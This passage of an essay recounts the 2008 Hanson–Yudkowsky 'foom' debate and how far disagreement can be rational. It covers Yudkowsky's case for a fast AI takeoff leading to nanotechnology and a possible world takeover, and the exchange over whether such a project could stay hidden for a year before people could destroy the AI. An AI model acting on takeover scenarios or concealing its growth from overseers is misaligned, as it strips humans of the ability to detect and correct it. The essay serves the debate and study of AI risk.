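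It goes wrong when one person doesn't fully trust the other's judgement. Suppose the second person thinks the first is overconfident and counts the announcement as only 2 to 1. If the second person replies with 25%, their separate evidence must be 1 to 6. If the first person notices this and still trusts their own 4 to 1, they arrive at 4 to 6, or 40%, while the second stays at 25%. They now disagree about how far to trust the first person's judgement, and more facts about coins won't help. Yudkowsky thought that arguments of this kind tend to end in "psychoanalysis and noise".

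According to him, people at that point say that the other person's arguments are plainly wrong, that he hasn't considered theirs, or that he is overconfident. He added that creationists say all of this about scientists.

A reader thought such disagreements could be reasonable, because evolution has given people slightly different starting assumptions and ways of thinking, and nobody knows how to remove the differences. Hanson replied that people can always move towards the other person's opinion, and that failing to do so is irrational if it makes them less accurate on average. But how far to move isn't obvious. If two people give the same event probabilities of 1% and 70%, the ordinary average is about 35%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 13%.

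Neither man changed his view much, and both gave their explanations in posts that same week. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, on 8 December, Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson pictured a world of sealed boxes, each much like a human worker but cheaper and more numerous. Yudkowsky looked inside the box and asked what a better design could do. He argued that there had to be a great deal of room to improve on the human brain, because evolution had thrown it together, it ran at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and it handled simple problems badly. He admitted that he tended to think about only one box at a time.

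Hanson replied in "What Core Argument?" that he couldn't find much of an argument in Yudkowsky's case. He understood Yudkowsky to claim that an AI might grow by 20 orders of magnitude, or more than 60 doublings, in about a week. He said that hardly any expert in AI or economic growth would expect this, and that the usual historical comparisons didn't suggest it. Yudkowsky compared it only to the origins of life and of human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that comparison. He likened himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that evolution's clumsiness meant better designs existed, but not that anyone could find many of them quickly.

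In the comments that followed, Yudkowsky said that 20 orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He had in mind some years to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson said he was measuring total capacity, roughly economic output, and that something able to take over a world of billions of people had to be about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one person. Yudkowsky said that just correcting the flaws in how scientists work, such as chasing bad ideas and stopping to go to the bathroom, would speed up their thinking a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy with no idea how to make a car.

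The next day Yudkowsky posted a list of his positions without justifying them, because he thought they had to establish what he believed before they could argue about why. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson observed that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard, but not unheard of, to keep a project secret for that long.

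Aumann's theorem didn't apply for a simple reason. After a month of daily argument, Hanson and Yudkowsky had still not established what event they were assigning probabilities to, so their opinions could hardly be common knowledge. This explains only part of the gap, because they still disagreed after clearing up the numbers. They also lacked a common starting point. Hanson started by assuming that capable systems consist of many parts that many people improve, while Yudkowsky assumed that a few deep insights produce most of a system's capability. Those assumptions led them to different precedents, which each man then took as support for his assumption.

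Hanson later adopted a more moderate view of disagreement. In *On Disagreement, Again* he writes that someone with ordinary expertise may reject a consensus only after finding a strong and specific way that the subject disables other people's judgement. For example, his wife can be sure he is snoring even though he denies it, because he is half asleep and can't judge. He thinks people should feel freer to disagree if they know a topic nearly as well as anyone alive but have no credentials or quick way to prove it. That describes Yudkowsky in 2008 rather well, though it doesn't make him right. Hanson adds the condition that such people should respect base rates and test their views as quickly as they can.

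*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* says that the foom debate never really resolved, but that the wider argument about a sudden leap progressed over the years. It gives most of the credit to Christiano, whose essay on takeoff speeds helped people stop talking past each other. He asked what the world would look like shortly before a takeoff, and in particular whether slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed it. People could argue about that without first agreeing on whether AI was more like farming or the origin of life.
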